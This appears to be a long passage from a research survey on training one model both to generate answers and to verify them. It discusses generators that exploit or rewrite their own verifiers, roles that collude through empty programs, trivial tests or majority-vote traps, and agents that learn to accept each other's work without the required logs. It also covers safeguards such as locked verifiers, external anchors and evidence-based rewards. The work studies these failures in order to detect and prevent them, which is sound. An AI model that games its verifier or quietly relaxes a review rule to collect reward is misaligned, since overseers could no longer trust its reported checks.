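With all four safeguards, the model gained about three points instead of losing nineteen. But the stabilized runs lasted 100 steps and the collapse was measured at 400, so the results don't show that the safeguards would have prevented it over the longer run. Each improvement among the stabilized runs also amounts to only about four of IFEval's 541 prompts, so it's hard to say how much any one safeguard contributed.

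The separate verifiers led to much higher scores, but their runs were at least twice as long, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of the difference would remain at equal length. The separate verifiers weren't especially strict. On the initial model's responses, GPT-OSS-20B accepted 87% of the requirements that were met and 28% of those that weren't, yet training against it raised IFEval by 8.5 points in 200 steps. A verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful if its verdicts are informative enough and its standards don't change.

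Dash and colleagues tested one model size on one kind of task, and Soft-SVeRL assumes that correct labels are available for practice at grading. A developer who uses self-verification because such labels are unavailable would not have the method's most dependable safeguard.

### Separating exploitation from judge rewriting

In Dash and colleagues' experiment, the generator could both exploit the verifier's existing mistakes and change the verifier. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) separated the two effects in a model that produces images.

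The main model, Scale-RAE, combines a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a 2.4-billion-parameter image generator. It first produces an image as a latent, a compact array of numbers that a decoder can turn into pixels. The language model can read the latent directly and judge whether it matches the prompt, and the strength of its "Yes" is the reward.

Training changed only small sets of added weights, called adapters, in both parts of the model. In the shared condition, the language model scored images with its adapter on, so every generator update could change the scoring. In the frozen condition, it scored them with the adapter off. The generator had the same trainable weights in both conditions. Chen and Pan treated the rewards as constants throughout, which removed the scoring term and left only the side effect.

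In half the runs on each side of this comparison, the researchers replaced the prompt-matching score with a measure of how well the model could recover an image after they added noise to it. This control tested whether training on any score from the model itself would do similar damage. Each of the four combinations had five runs of 2,000 steps. The table shows changes on GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, and the variety of images the model produced for the same prompt, where 1 is the original level.

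| Score used as reward | Weights used for scoring | Change in GenEval | Variety of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | Frozen | −7.6 points | 0.91 |
| Match with the prompt | Shared | −9.4 points | 0.85 |
| Recovery from noise | Frozen | −0.3 points | 0.60 |
| Recovery from noise | Shared | −0.2 points | 0.56 |

Training against a frozen verifier produced about four-fifths of the larger loss. The generator had learned to exploit the verifier's existing mistakes, so changes to the verifier cannot explain most of the decline. Training on recovery from noise made the images less varied but barely changed the GenEval score, which suggests that reduced variety didn't cause the decline either.

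On its own, the extra 1.8-point loss with shared weights would be weak evidence that training the generator rewrote the judge. Chen and Pan also compared the rise in the model's own score with the change in scores from an external panel of three image-scoring models. The gap between the two was larger in every shared run than in any frozen run. If sharing made no difference, a separation this complete would occur by chance one time in 252. But a more lenient verifier widens this gap automatically, so a wider gap doesn't establish that the model became worse at judging images.

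The researchers tested that directly with a fixed probe. Before training, they assembled 300 prompts, each with one latent that matched it and one that didn't. They had the model score the same latents throughout training and recorded how often it ranked the matching one higher (AUC, where 0.5 is chance). The frozen verifier stayed at 0.812. The shared verifier fell to a median of 0.630, losing more than half of its advantage over chance, and did worse in all five runs. Since the latents never changed, the loss must have come from the scoring.

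The probe detects a different problem from the leniency in the proof example. Raising every score by the same amount would leave the AUC unchanged, but Scale-RAE's verifier had lost some of its ability to rank images. A developer should therefore record both the ranking accuracy on a fixed set and the share of wrong answers accepted.

People could see the failures but could easily miss them. Three raters compared images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had produced them. When they had a preference, they judged the original model's images more faithful to the prompt in 68% of comparisons with the frozen condition and 74% with the shared one. They had no clear preference about visual quality. Most of the errors they found involved actions, positions or context. In one example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer.

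### Why freezing the verifier wasn't enough

The frozen verifier kept its score on the probe but became less useful on new images. The correlation between its scores and the external panel's fell from 0.76 at the start to 0.18 by the end. Since the verifier hadn't changed, the drop was due to staleness.

Chen and Pan then ran five rounds of 2,000 steps, refreshing the verifier between rounds by training it on the generator's latest images and then freezing it again. The verifier labeled these images itself, so the labels added no independent information. Each refresh raised its agreement with the panel for a while, but agreement declined again within every round, and the peak fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth.

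Their repair starts with locking the verifier after 250 steps. Until that point, the model scores images with its current weights. The researchers then save a copy of those weights and use it for all later scoring, while the generator continues to train. They compared this setup with three others in a separate set of runs. One of them scored images with a moving average of the shared weights, which follows the generator's changes more slowly.

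| Weights used for scoring | Loss of AUC on the probe | Change in the panel's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.18 | −1.19 |
| Moving average of the shared weights | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| Locked after 250 steps | 0.056 | −0.54 |
| Frozen from the start | 0 | −0.58 |

Locking removed 89% of the extra divergence that sharing had caused. The panel's score still fell by more than three times the margin Chen and Pan allowed for chance, because the generator could exploit the locked copy.

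The 250-step delay was meant to keep the verifier from becoming stale so soon. It made little difference to the panel's score (−0.54 versus −0.58, with overlapping individual runs). It also weakened the verifier, which in an eighth of the training time lost about a third as much AUC as the shared verifier lost over the whole run. Freezing a good verifier at the start may be just as safe.

### External scores on a sixteenth of the images

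The other part of the repair addresses exploitation. After the lock, the researchers decoded one image in 16 and replaced its reward with the external panel's score, which served as an anchor by tying the reward to something outside the model. The drop in the panel's score shrank from 0.54 to 0.03. With the shared verifier, the same number of anchors left a drop of 0.59, and even anchoring a quarter of the images left a drop of 0.27. Each anchor was more effective after the lock because the anchors no longer also had to offset changes to the judge.

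A KL penalty didn't provide the same protection. At each of the seven strengths Chen and Pan tried, either the model's own score missed its target increase or the panel's score fell. Weak penalties allowed exploitation, and strong ones prevented most change of any kind. The exploits were images that the original model could plausibly have produced, which a KL penalty does little to discourage. All these runs used the shared verifier. A KL penalty might work better with a locked one, but nobody has tested that combination.

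The panel supplied the anchors, so its scores can't show whether the repair worked, but GenEval had no role in the reward. The table gives results for Scale-RAE and for Show-o2, a model with a different architecture.

| Source of the reward | Images scored externally | GenEval, Scale-RAE | GenEval, Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | None | 49.5 | 73.0 |
| Locked verifier | None | 44.9 | 69.4 |
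| Locked verifier and anchors | 1/16 | 54.4 | 75.5 |
| Same, scoring each image at several noise levels | 1/16 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| Same, with anchors placed where scoring has drifted | 1/16 | 60.2 | 79.2 |
| External panel alone | All | 51.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a separate vision-language model, alone | All | 56.0 | 76.8 |

Anchors turned a loss into a gain on both models. On Scale-RAE they added 9.5 points, more than the two refinements combined. Each training step with anchors took 2.64 seconds, compared with 7.43 when the panel scored every image.

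More external scoring didn't always help. With the simpler method, anchoring a quarter of Scale-RAE's images gave a score of 53.1, slightly lower than anchoring a sixteenth. When the entire reward came from the panel, the panel's score rose by 1.39, but GenEval rose by only two points. A generator can also exploit an external judge once that judge's scores are part of the reward, so developers need a different judge for evaluation.

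The first refinement adds noise to each finished latent and sums the verifier's scores at four noise levels, including zero. To score well, an image then has to match the prompt at several noise levels, which is harder with a trick that works only on the finished latent.

The other refinement uses the locked copy to decide when to get external scores and for which images. For each image, the method compares the current weights' score with the locked copy's. A difference shows that the scoring has changed since the lock. When these differences are large compared with recent steps, the method sends the panel the three of the group's 12 images whose scores have risen most. It then uses the panel's results to estimate how much to correct the rewards of the other nine. The current weights serve only as a warning at this stage, since the reward comes from the locked copy and the panel.

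This targeting beat evenly scheduled anchors by 1.7 GenEval points on Scale-RAE when the panel scored one image in 16, and by 3.4 points when it scored one in 64. It made no clear difference at one in four, where there were enough anchors that their placement mattered less.

### How far the image results apply to text

The side effect can occur in any model that writes and grades answers with shared trainable weights. The size and direction of the change depend on how the two tasks use those weights, so the fall from 0.812 to 0.630 can't be used to predict what would happen in a language model that grades proofs. Scale-RAE's verifier also gives its score without writing reasoning, and nobody has repeated the two-by-two comparison with a verifier that does.

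Chen and Pan note that the lock, the anchors and the targeting need only a score for each output, so they remain well defined for models that generate token by token, as language models do. The noise levels have no direct equivalent in such models, but Chen and Pan suggest scoring partial outputs instead. They tested none of this on a text generator. The simpler version, with a locked verifier and anchors, worked on both image models without the extra noise levels, so it is the most promising part for text as well as the easiest to adapt.

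Evidence from text models supports the finding that exploitation can cause much of the harm. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge their own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained the models on these verdicts with direct preference optimization. The models had to answer in a format that suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

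Zhou then had a frozen copy of the original model judge the wrong answers from before and after training. The share it accepted rose from 65% to 89%. The copy couldn't have become more lenient, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing. Judges from other model families also accepted more of them. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 76% to 92%. Changes to the judge may have contributed to the original inflation, but the frozen copy's results show that most of it could happen without them.

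A control run rewarded exact matches with the known answers. It changed the same shared weights, yet the gap between the model's acceptance rate and its accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Generator updates therefore don't always distort a model's judgment noticeably, at least over short runs like these. When the models could reason before answering, their accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap after training was much smaller, at 9 to 13 points.

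Zhou reduced exploitation by making the verifier commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. The verifier then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, whereas a prompt that only told it to recompute the answer left the rate at 71.9%. The method works when answers are short enough to compare, so it is less useful for proofs. It also depends on the verifier solving the problem correctly, and it wouldn't stop updates to the generator from changing a verifier that shares its weights.

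Some language models are already trained with a locked judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the initial generator as its judge to keep the feedback stable, and DeepSeekMath-V2 holds its verifier fixed during each stage of generator training.

A locked copy of the verifier normally adds a second set of weights to memory, but with adapters it adds little. Chen and Pan store only the copy's adapter and reuse the unchanged base weights, so the generator and verifier can still share most of one network.

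## When the two roles reward each other without doing the task

Locking a verifier stops generator updates from changing its standards, but the two roles can still get more reward by making each other's work easier, for instance if the generator writes answers that are trivial to grade. Researchers often call this collusion, meaning that two roles raise each other's reward without doing the task better, whether or not any model intends it.

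### Answers that are easy to grade

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model both to write programs and to judge them in pairs. For each problem, the model writes four programs, and ground-truth tests label each one correct ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$). This label is the generator's reward. As the verifier, the model reads two programs and gives each a score $v$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The training objective is the generator's reward plus $\lambda$ times the verifier's reward.

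Suppose the verifier trains on any pair of programs. On a hard problem, the model's programs pass 10% of the time, so the generator earns 0.1 on average, and the verifier earns 0.6 on average for judging them. With $\lambda$ at 1, the total is 0.7. If the model submits empty programs instead, the generator earns nothing, but the verifier can confidently score both programs 0 and earn the full reward of 1. The total rises to 1 even though the model has stopped writing code. Singh and colleagues call this the empty solution loop.

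Whether training follows that incentive depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. GRPO normally applies the verifier's reward only to the words of the verdict and treats the programs as fixed text in the prompt, so the generator gets no direct reward for writing an empty program. Training would favor empty programs only through some other route, such as a single reward for both roles' output or a side effect of verdict training on the shared weights. On a hard problem, the generator's own reward would do little to prevent this, because if all four programs fail, each has an advantage of zero.

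The logs would show the verifier's reward rising while the programs get shorter and fewer of them pass the tests. A developer who plots only the combined reward would see an improvement, so the logs should show each role's reward separately, along with the share of programs that are empty or don't run.

The repair is a rule about pairs. The verifier trains only on pairs that contain at least one correct program, so two empty programs earn it nothing. A second rule, built into the verifier's reward, deals with a different collapse:

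$$r_{\text{verif}}=\frac12\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}}\mathbb{I}\big(|v_i-y_i|\le 0.2\big)\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the score is within 0.2 of the label and 0 otherwise. Without it, a verifier that scores every program 0.5 always earns 0.5. If half the programs are correct and the verifier can't distinguish them from the rest, guessing 0 or 1 also earns 0.5 on average, so the verifier gains nothing by guessing. Scores clustered near 0.5 are a warning sign of this problem. With the indicator, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, while guessing 0 or 1 still earns 0.5 on average. The threshold probably matters most early in training, because once the verifier does better than chance, it earns more by guessing 0 or 1 even without the indicator.

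Under the pairing rule, the verifier never trains on a pair of wrong programs, so it may learn to treat one program in each pair as right. That does no harm when it only ranks programs, but a developer who wants it to accept or reject them should test it on pairs where both are wrong.

Singh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way for 150 steps. When it chose among 16 of its own programs, it solved 53.9% of problems on the LiveCodeBench v5 coding benchmark, compared with 47.4% for a model trained jointly to score programs one at a time. On three benchmarks, its single attempts were also correct 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more often than those of a model trained only to write code. All the labels came from running tests, so agreement between the roles can't explain these gains. But the main results include no run without the pairing rule, so they don't show how often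 the empty solution loop would occur or how much the rule contributed.

### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Those rules depend on knowing which programs are correct. Some methods work without correctness labels by having the model answer each problem many times and treating the most common answer as correct. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), for example, rewards each answer that matches the most common one.

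Rewarding attempts that match the most common answer can work surprisingly well at first, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 14, and out of ten attempts, two say 12, one says 14 and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 12. This wrongly rewards two attempts and wrongly penalizes one, but correctly penalizes the other seven, so 70% of the rewards are right. Training then makes 12 more common. Once nine attempts say 12 and one says 14, every reward is wrong, even though the average reward has risen from 0.2 to 0.9.

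*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the consensus trap. In a TTRL run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the share of majority answers that were right stayed near 70%. In the logs, the developer would see rising reward and fewer distinct answers per problem. Both also occur when a model is really improving, so the developer needs known answers for at least a sample of problems to tell the two cases apart.

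One fix is to discard problems on which the attempts disagree, since a narrow majority is more likely to be wrong. Pan and colleagues tried this with two thresholds. It improved the labels early on, but training made all the answers more uniform, so wrong majorities also cleared the threshold and the advantage disappeared.

CoVerRL instead has the model check the reasoning behind the majority answer. For each problem:

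1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the provisional label.
2. In the verifier role, it judges up to eight of the solutions that reached that answer.
3. If half or more of the verdicts are "wrong", the problem is left out of that update.
4. Otherwise the generator earns reward for matching the majority. The verifier earns reward for accepting the majority solutions and for rejecting a solution with the least common answer, with equal numbers of each.
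5. When the verifier rejects a solution, the model also practises revising it.

With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct rewards stayed above 90%, and the share of correct labels rose from 75% to nearly 88%. Across three models and four benchmarks, accuracy on first attempts averaged 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with TTRL. The advantage was 4.7 to 5.9 points after the models checked and revised their answers.

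Pan and colleagues also report that verification accuracy rose from around 55% to over 85%, but those figures are for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the MATH500 benchmark (54.0% to 86.5%). The other two models reached 81.2% and 77.2% on that benchmark, and one of them got slightly worse at verifying answers to science questions.

Much of the rise in verification accuracy on MATH500 reflects a better generator. The models were judging their own answers, and Qwen2.5-7B's first attempts went from 50.1% correct to 76.8%. A verifier that approved every answer would therefore have gained the same 27 points. The trained verifier beat that baseline by about 4 points before training and about 10 points after it. RewardBench is a cleaner measure because its mathematics solutions come from elsewhere and don't change. Qwen2.5-7B's score there rose from 49.7 to 60.9, so the verifier did improve, but by much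 less than the MATH500 result suggests.

### What a verifier can learn from votes

A verifier trained on majority votes can still learn to reject unsound reasoning on a problem where the majority is wrong. The majority is right on most problems, and the verifier can learn from those what sound reasoning looks like.

As with any vote, this fails when the model makes the same error consistently, and here the verifier also learns to accept that error. In the example with 14 and 12, the labels can even be reversed, because the right answer appeared only once and the verifier could learn to reject it. Filtering also fails to remove the hardest errors, because the wrong answers that survive are those on which the generator and verifier agree.

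With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the verifier filtered out about 22% of wrong samples early in training and nearly 50% later, while discarding about 5% of correct ones. If 70% of majority answers are right, removing half the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones raises that share to about 82%, a useful gain that still leaves nearly one label in five wrong. Among samples whose answer had won more than a fifth of the votes, the verifier caught only about 40% of errors.

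The verifier also had to keep learning. On MATH500, 69.0% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's first attempts were correct with the full method, 67.1% without the filter, and 64.6% when the verifier was not trained, slightly below TTRL's 65.1%.

Training on votes can also produce a verifier that rejects everything, as Tango's did at first. When Pan and colleagues combined majority labels with an earlier method that didn't balance the examples, the verifier's acceptance of correct answers fell almost to zero, and final accuracy dropped from about 45% to nearly zero. CoVerRL avoided this with balanced examples and GRPO, but the comparison changed both at once, so it doesn't separate their effects. In another run, the verifier gave its verdicts without extended reasoning. Its responses shrank from over 500 tokens to a stock phrase within 100 steps, and it became much less accurate, so it's worth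 logging response length for the verifier as well as the generator.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, so none of this transfers easily to proofs.

### Tests that are too easy

A model can verify code by writing tests for it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that this creates a dilemma when the same model also writes the code. If the model can see the code while writing tests, it can write trivial ones that the code is sure to pass, but if it can't, its tests are generic and miss bugs specific to that program.

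Code-A1's own reward formulas show how easy tests could pay. Let $p$ be the share of tests that the code passes. Before any earlier failures have been stored, and if all the tests are valid, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{code}}=p,\qquad R_{\text{test}}=\alpha+(1-\alpha)(1-p)$$

The test-writing reward gives weight $\alpha$ to valid tests and the remaining weight to tests that the code fails. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the two roles' rewards add up to $1+p/2$, where $p$ is the rate at which the code passes the tests. The total is 1.2 for tests that the code passes 40% of the time and 1.5 for tests that it always passes. A model that collected both rewards would do best by writing trivial tests, even though hard tests earn more for the test-writing role alone. As with the empty programs, this matters only if the algorithm credits the tests with the code's reward or the shared parameters link the two.

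Code-A1 uses separate models to write the code and the tests. The test writer sees each program and gets more reward when its tests expose a failure, while the code writer gets more reward when its program passes. The system first runs every test on a known correct solution, removing invalid tests and correcting wrong expected outputs, so the test writer can't gain reward from tests that require a wrong answer. It also stores tests that earlier programs failed, and later programs have to pass those too.

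Seeing the code can help a test writer find bugs that human-written tests miss. In one example, a program had to list every distinct set of three numbers with a given sum. The model's version passed the human-written tests but could list the same set twice. After training, the test writer exposed the bug with the numbers −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a target of 0.

The table gives average scores on three coding benchmarks.

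| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21% | 60.84% | 68.35% |
| Human-written tests | 56.23% | 65.14% | 70.37% |
| Self-play, one model that doesn't see the code when writing tests | 55.88% | 64.67% | 70.39% |
| Code-A1 | 56.95% | 66.15% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 scored highest at every model size, but its lead over self-play was only 1.07 points for the smallest model and 0.33 for the largest. Each score averages 32 sampled answers per problem, which reduces sampling noise but not variation between training runs. At 1.5 billion parameters, self-play produced more than four-fifths of Code-A1's improvement.

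The comparison also changes both the number of models and what the test writer can see. An ablation at 1.5 billion parameters provides some of the missing evidence.

| | Test writer sees the code | Test writer doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| One model | No result | 55.88% |
| Two models | 56.95% | 55.00% |

Without seeing the code, two models did slightly worse than one. Letting the two models see the code added almost two points, so access to the code probably accounts for Code-A1's lead. Wang and colleagues kept their single self-play model from seeing the code because they expected it to write trivial tests. The comparison therefore doesn't measure whether it would have, which is the result needed to test the argument about collusion.

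Using separate models for the code writer and test writer doesn't prevent trivial tests if the test writer isn't rewarded for finding bugs. When Wang and colleagues trained two models with $\alpha$ set to 1, the test writer was rewarded only for validity and converged on trivial tests. The code writer earned more reward but learned less. A developer can detect this failure by running the generated tests on programs with known bugs. If the code's pass rate rises while the tests catch fewer of those bugs, the tests are getting easier.

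### One model scored by execution

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) keeps both roles in one base model but gives each its own adapter. The test-writing role produces inputs without expected outputs. The system runs 16 candidate programs on 16 inputs and records which programs crash or run out of time.

The test writer is trained on how each input divides the programs. An input counts as good if some programs pass and others fail, and as bad if every program passes, so trivial inputs earn no reward. If every program fails, the system discards the input because it may be invalid. This removes most of the incentive to write easy tests, and it doesn't require a second full model.

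On the CodeContests benchmark, ACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 41.7% to 46.7%. In an ablation, replacing the trained test writer with random test generation lowered the score from 34.8% to 30.7%. The 34.8% is supposed to be the full method's score, but the full method scored 46.7% in the main results, and even the untrained model scored 41.7%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the ablation is weak evidence.

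Scoring by execution also creates a new loophole, which the paper names as a risk. A program can catch every exception and print something, and so survive any input that would otherwise crash it. A warning sign would be programs that survive more of the generated inputs without passing more tests that check their output. ACE limits the damage by training only on programs that pass at least 80% of the ground-truth tests. The paper accurately describes its training as needing no ground-truth code, but those tests still tie the reward to correctness.

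### Judges that favour their own answers

A model may also favour its own outputs when grading them. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work that found models biased towards accepting their own samples, even incorrect ones. If the model's judgements are used as the reward, this bias would reinforce whatever the model already tends to write.

A judge's high acceptance rate for its own wrong answers isn't enough to show self-preference, though. The judge may accept other models' wrong answers just as often, or other judges may accept the same answers too, as they did in Zhou's experiment. A better test gives the judge wrong answers to the same problems from itself and from other models, without labeling which model wrote each one. If it accepts 60% of its own and 40% of the others', that suggests self-preference, although the judge could also be making the same mistakes when grading as when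 answering. Having several unrelated judges grade the same answers would help distinguish these explanations.

Comparing answers in pairs avoids part of the problem. When both answers come from the judge's own model, any general bonus for its own style applies to both and cancels out. Singh and colleagues describe a model that scored 16 of its programs one at a time, gave 12 of them a perfect score, and then chose one that was too slow to pass. It chose a correct program when it compared them in pairs. With 64 model calls for each method, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 45% on coding benchmarks by comparing pairs and 33% by scoring programs separately. These results show that comparisons are more informative, but not that self-preference caused the tied scores, since general leniency could also produce them. Comparison also can't establish that the better of two answers is correct.

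### Accepting without evidence

Two models can also learn to approve each other's work while their weights stay fixed. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that work together over ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In every episode, each agent completes a task and then reviews the other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. But the logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and each agent can send only about 1,000, so the rule always requires rejection.

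The feedback gives a verdict 10 points if it matches whether the work was correct. If the other agent is right with probability $p$, accepting without evidence earns $10p$ points on average and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$, so accepting earns more whenever $p$ is above one half. Here $p$ is about 0.87, so accepting earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting, as the rule requires, earns 1.3. Tango's verifier had the opposite incentive, to reject, because most of the early solutions it saw were wrong.

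A fixed penalty for accepting wrong work doesn't solve this. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, with an extra penalty of $\lambda$ for accepting wrong work. Accepting without evidence still pays unless

$$\lambda \ge \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The penalty has to be about 11 when $p$ is 0.87, 36 when it is 0.95 and 196 when it is 0.99. The better the agents are at their tasks, the stronger their incentive to skip the check.

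PROVE's reward depends on the evidence instead.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better than accepting for every value of $p$. With the log, an agent gets more reward for a correct verdict than for refusing to check, so it can't do best by rejecting everything.

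Luo and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with this reward, using 192 interactions of six episodes each. On ten held-out task sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while the agents' success at their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. Both results depended on also rewarding the agents for solving their own tasks. After four training updates, task success was 80.8% without this task reward and 86.7% with it. Both agents accepted without the log in 25.0% of episodes without the task reward and 8.3% with it.

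Task success was already high while the agents were approving each other's work unchecked, so it would not have revealed the problem. The sign to look for is a rising acceptance rate without a matching rise in the share of acceptances backed by evidence. Luo and colleagues could measure this with a program that checks whether the log arrived almost word for word. The method needs such a check, so it doesn't directly apply when judging the evidence is the hard part, as with proofs. The results also come from a single environment. When messages were long enough to carry the log, the trained agents still accepted without a complete copy in 33.0% of verdicts, down from 47.5%, although in many of those cases the copy was nearly complete or differed only in formatting.

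The untrained agents explained their behaviour openly. After feedback marked a rejection as wrong, they often wrote a private note relaxing the rule, and in 72% of those cases they accepted without the log in the next episode. Luo and colleagues argue that this requires no intent to deceive, since each agent is responding to accurate feedback about its own verdicts.

Another of their experiments supports that reading. An untrained agent accepted without the log in 72.5% of its verdicts when paired with another untrained agent, and in 69.0% when paired with a trained agent that rarely did so. If the agents had been trading approvals, we would expect the untrained agent to accept less often when its partner rarely approved in return. Showing that agents had agreed to cooperate would take other evidence, such as messages proposing a deal or approvals that depend on receiving one in return.

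## Testing whether joint training was what helped

Papers on joint training usually report that the joint system scored higher than a baseline. But the joint system often has other advantages over the baseline, and any of them could explain the higher score.

### Other explanations for a higher score

A verifier that trains during the run usually gets new labels, such as the known answers that Tango uses, while a frozen verifier gets none. Those labels might have helped a frozen verifier just as much if it had trained on them before the run.

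Verifier training also takes computation, which the baseline could have spent on generating more answers per problem. Some joint systems grade every step of a solution, which gives the generator more detailed rewards than a single grade for the whole solution. A fixed verifier can grade steps too.

The baseline's verifier may also be weak from the start. If it was never trained to judge answers, the joint system may do better simply because its verifier was. A fairer baseline would use a verifier that was trained beforehand and then frozen. Finally, a co-trained verifier learns from the generator's recent answers. That is one of the main arguments for updating a verifier, but it isn't an argument for sharing weights, because a separate model can learn from the same answers.

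*Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (Qiu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard these explanations are to separate. Its method, ADPO, uses known answers to train one model to answer questions about images and then score its own answers. On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, the model answered each problem eight times and picked the answer it scored highest, which was right 65.0% of the time. A model trained only to answer reached 62.9% by taking the most common of eight answers. On single attempts, the jointly trained model scored 62.4% and the answer-only model 62.2%. Joint training had barely changed the generator's accuracy, and most of the gain came from choosing among its answers.

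Qiu and colleagues also report that a separate verifier reached only 60.8%. That verifier was the model trained only to answer, so it had not been trained to judge. The comparison therefore can't show whether sharing weights is better than training a separate verifier on the same labels.

They also had each model judge the other's answers, which is more informative. On MathVista, when choosing among eight of ADPO's answers, ADPO scored 65.0% and the answer-only model 62.3%. When choosing among the answer-only model's answers, ADPO scored 60.5% and the answer-only model 60.8%. So on this benchmark, ADPO was the better judge only of its own answers. It had trained on answers like those, and a separate verifier could be trained on them too.

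A real improvement in the generator doesn't show that exploitation fell. Suppose a generator goes from 40% to 50% correct while its verifier goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60%. The benchmark score rises by 10 points, but wrong answers that the verifier accepts rise from 12% of all answers to 30%.

### Five runs that separate the explanations

A developer could distinguish between most of these explanations with five training runs. In the proof example, every run starts from the same model, which can already write and grade proofs. The generator's only reward is the single grade the verifier gives each proof.

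- Fixed: a frozen copy of the starting model grades the proofs.
- Separate: a second copy grades the proofs and trains on experts' grades of the generator's recent work.
- Shared: one model writes and grades proofs, and trains on the same number of expert grades.
- Locked: one model trains on both tasks as in the shared run, but a frozen copy of the starting model supplies the reward.
- Unlabeled: one model does everything as in the shared run, but the majority of its own verdicts replaces each expert grade.

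Each question about joint training then has its own comparison.

| Question | Runs to compare |
|---|---|
| Does updating the verifier on fresh labels help? | Separate and fixed |
| Does sharing weights help when the labels are the same? | Shared and separate |
| Should the current weights supply the reward? | Shared and locked |
| Does practice at grading improve the proofs? | Locked and fixed |
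| Do the ground-truth labels matter? | Shared and unlabeled |

The runs can't use the same graded proofs, because their generators soon write different ones. The developer can instead match the number of grades, the graders and the rule for choosing which proofs to grade. The separate run still has more grades than the fixed run, and they cover newer proofs. An optional sixth run would show whether the number of grades or the newness of the proofs matters more. In that run, the developer would first train the fixed verifier on the same number of additional grades, but of the starting model's proofs.

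To match computation between the runs, the developer has to count everything used for writing answers, grading them and updating weights. The run with a fixed verifier skips verifier training, so with equal computation it gets more generator updates. The extra updates may hurt it by giving the generator more time to exploit the verifier. The developer should therefore compare the runs at equal computation and again at equal numbers of generator updates, using a separate set of problems to choose each run's best checkpoint.

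Each arrangement needs several runs with different random seeds. If two arrangements were equally good, a given one would still come out ahead half the time with a single run of each. With three runs of each, all three of its runs would beat all three of the other's only 5% of the time.

Every checkpoint needs two measurements. First, a judge not used in training grades new proofs for a fixed set of problems. If experts do this grading, they should not be the people who supplied the training labels, because any mistakes they repeated would go unnoticed. Second, the verifier regrades a fixed set of a few hundred good and bad proofs, including known exploits, to show whether its standards have changed. No run trains on these proofs.

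The table shows how the results might look. All of its numbers are invented.

| Run | Correct proofs | Wrong share of accepted proofs | Good proofs accepted, fixed set | Bad proofs accepted, fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 25% | 90% | 20% |
| Fixed | 44% | 45% | 90% | 20% |
| Separate | 55% | 15% | 91% | 12% |
| Shared | 57% | 22% | 92% | 19% |
| Locked | 47% | 43% | 90% | 20% |
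| Unlabeled | 38% | 55% | 97% | 48% |

The shared run gains 13 points over the fixed run, but the separate run gains 11 with the same labels, so sharing weights adds at most two. A paper without the separate run might credit sharing with the whole gain. The shared run also has more exploitation than the separate run, although it produces a slightly higher number of correct proofs.

The results on the fixed set suggest why. The separate verifier learned from expert grades to reject more bad proofs, while the shared verifier hardly improved with the same number of labels. Generator updates probably undid much of what the shared verifier learned. In the unlabeled run, the verifier became much more lenient and the generator got worse. The locked run did slightly better than the fixed run, so practice at grading helped slightly by itself.

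Of the experiments described so far, Chen and Pan's two-by-two image study comes closest to this design, but it had no separate verifier trained on ground-truth labels. Code-A1's comparison with self-play is harder to interpret because it changes two things at once.

### Updating or freezing the verifier without known answers

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, tested whether it helps to keep training the verifier role of a shared model. Their method, TTRL-CoCoV, builds on majority-vote training and uses no known answers. The model attempts each problem 64 times, and the next step depends on how many attempts agree:

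- If at least 60% agree, their answer becomes the label for the generator. The verifier also trains on it.
- If between 40% and 60% agree, their answer becomes the label, and the verifier plays no part.
- If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier judges the five most common answers eight times each. The label is the most common answer that gets more than half of its verdicts in favour. If no answer does, the method skips the problem.

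Suppose 30% of attempts end in the answer 12 and 25% end in 14. If the verifier accepts 12 in three of eight verdicts and 14 in six of eight, the label becomes 14, whereas an ordinary vote would pick 12. These same labels determine which answers count as right when the verifier is rewarded, and it is penalized more for accepting a wrong answer (−0.8) than for rejecting a right one (−0.3). On problems with high agreement, the generator also gets a small bonus for solutions that match the label and have an unusual length, which is meant to keep its solutions varied.

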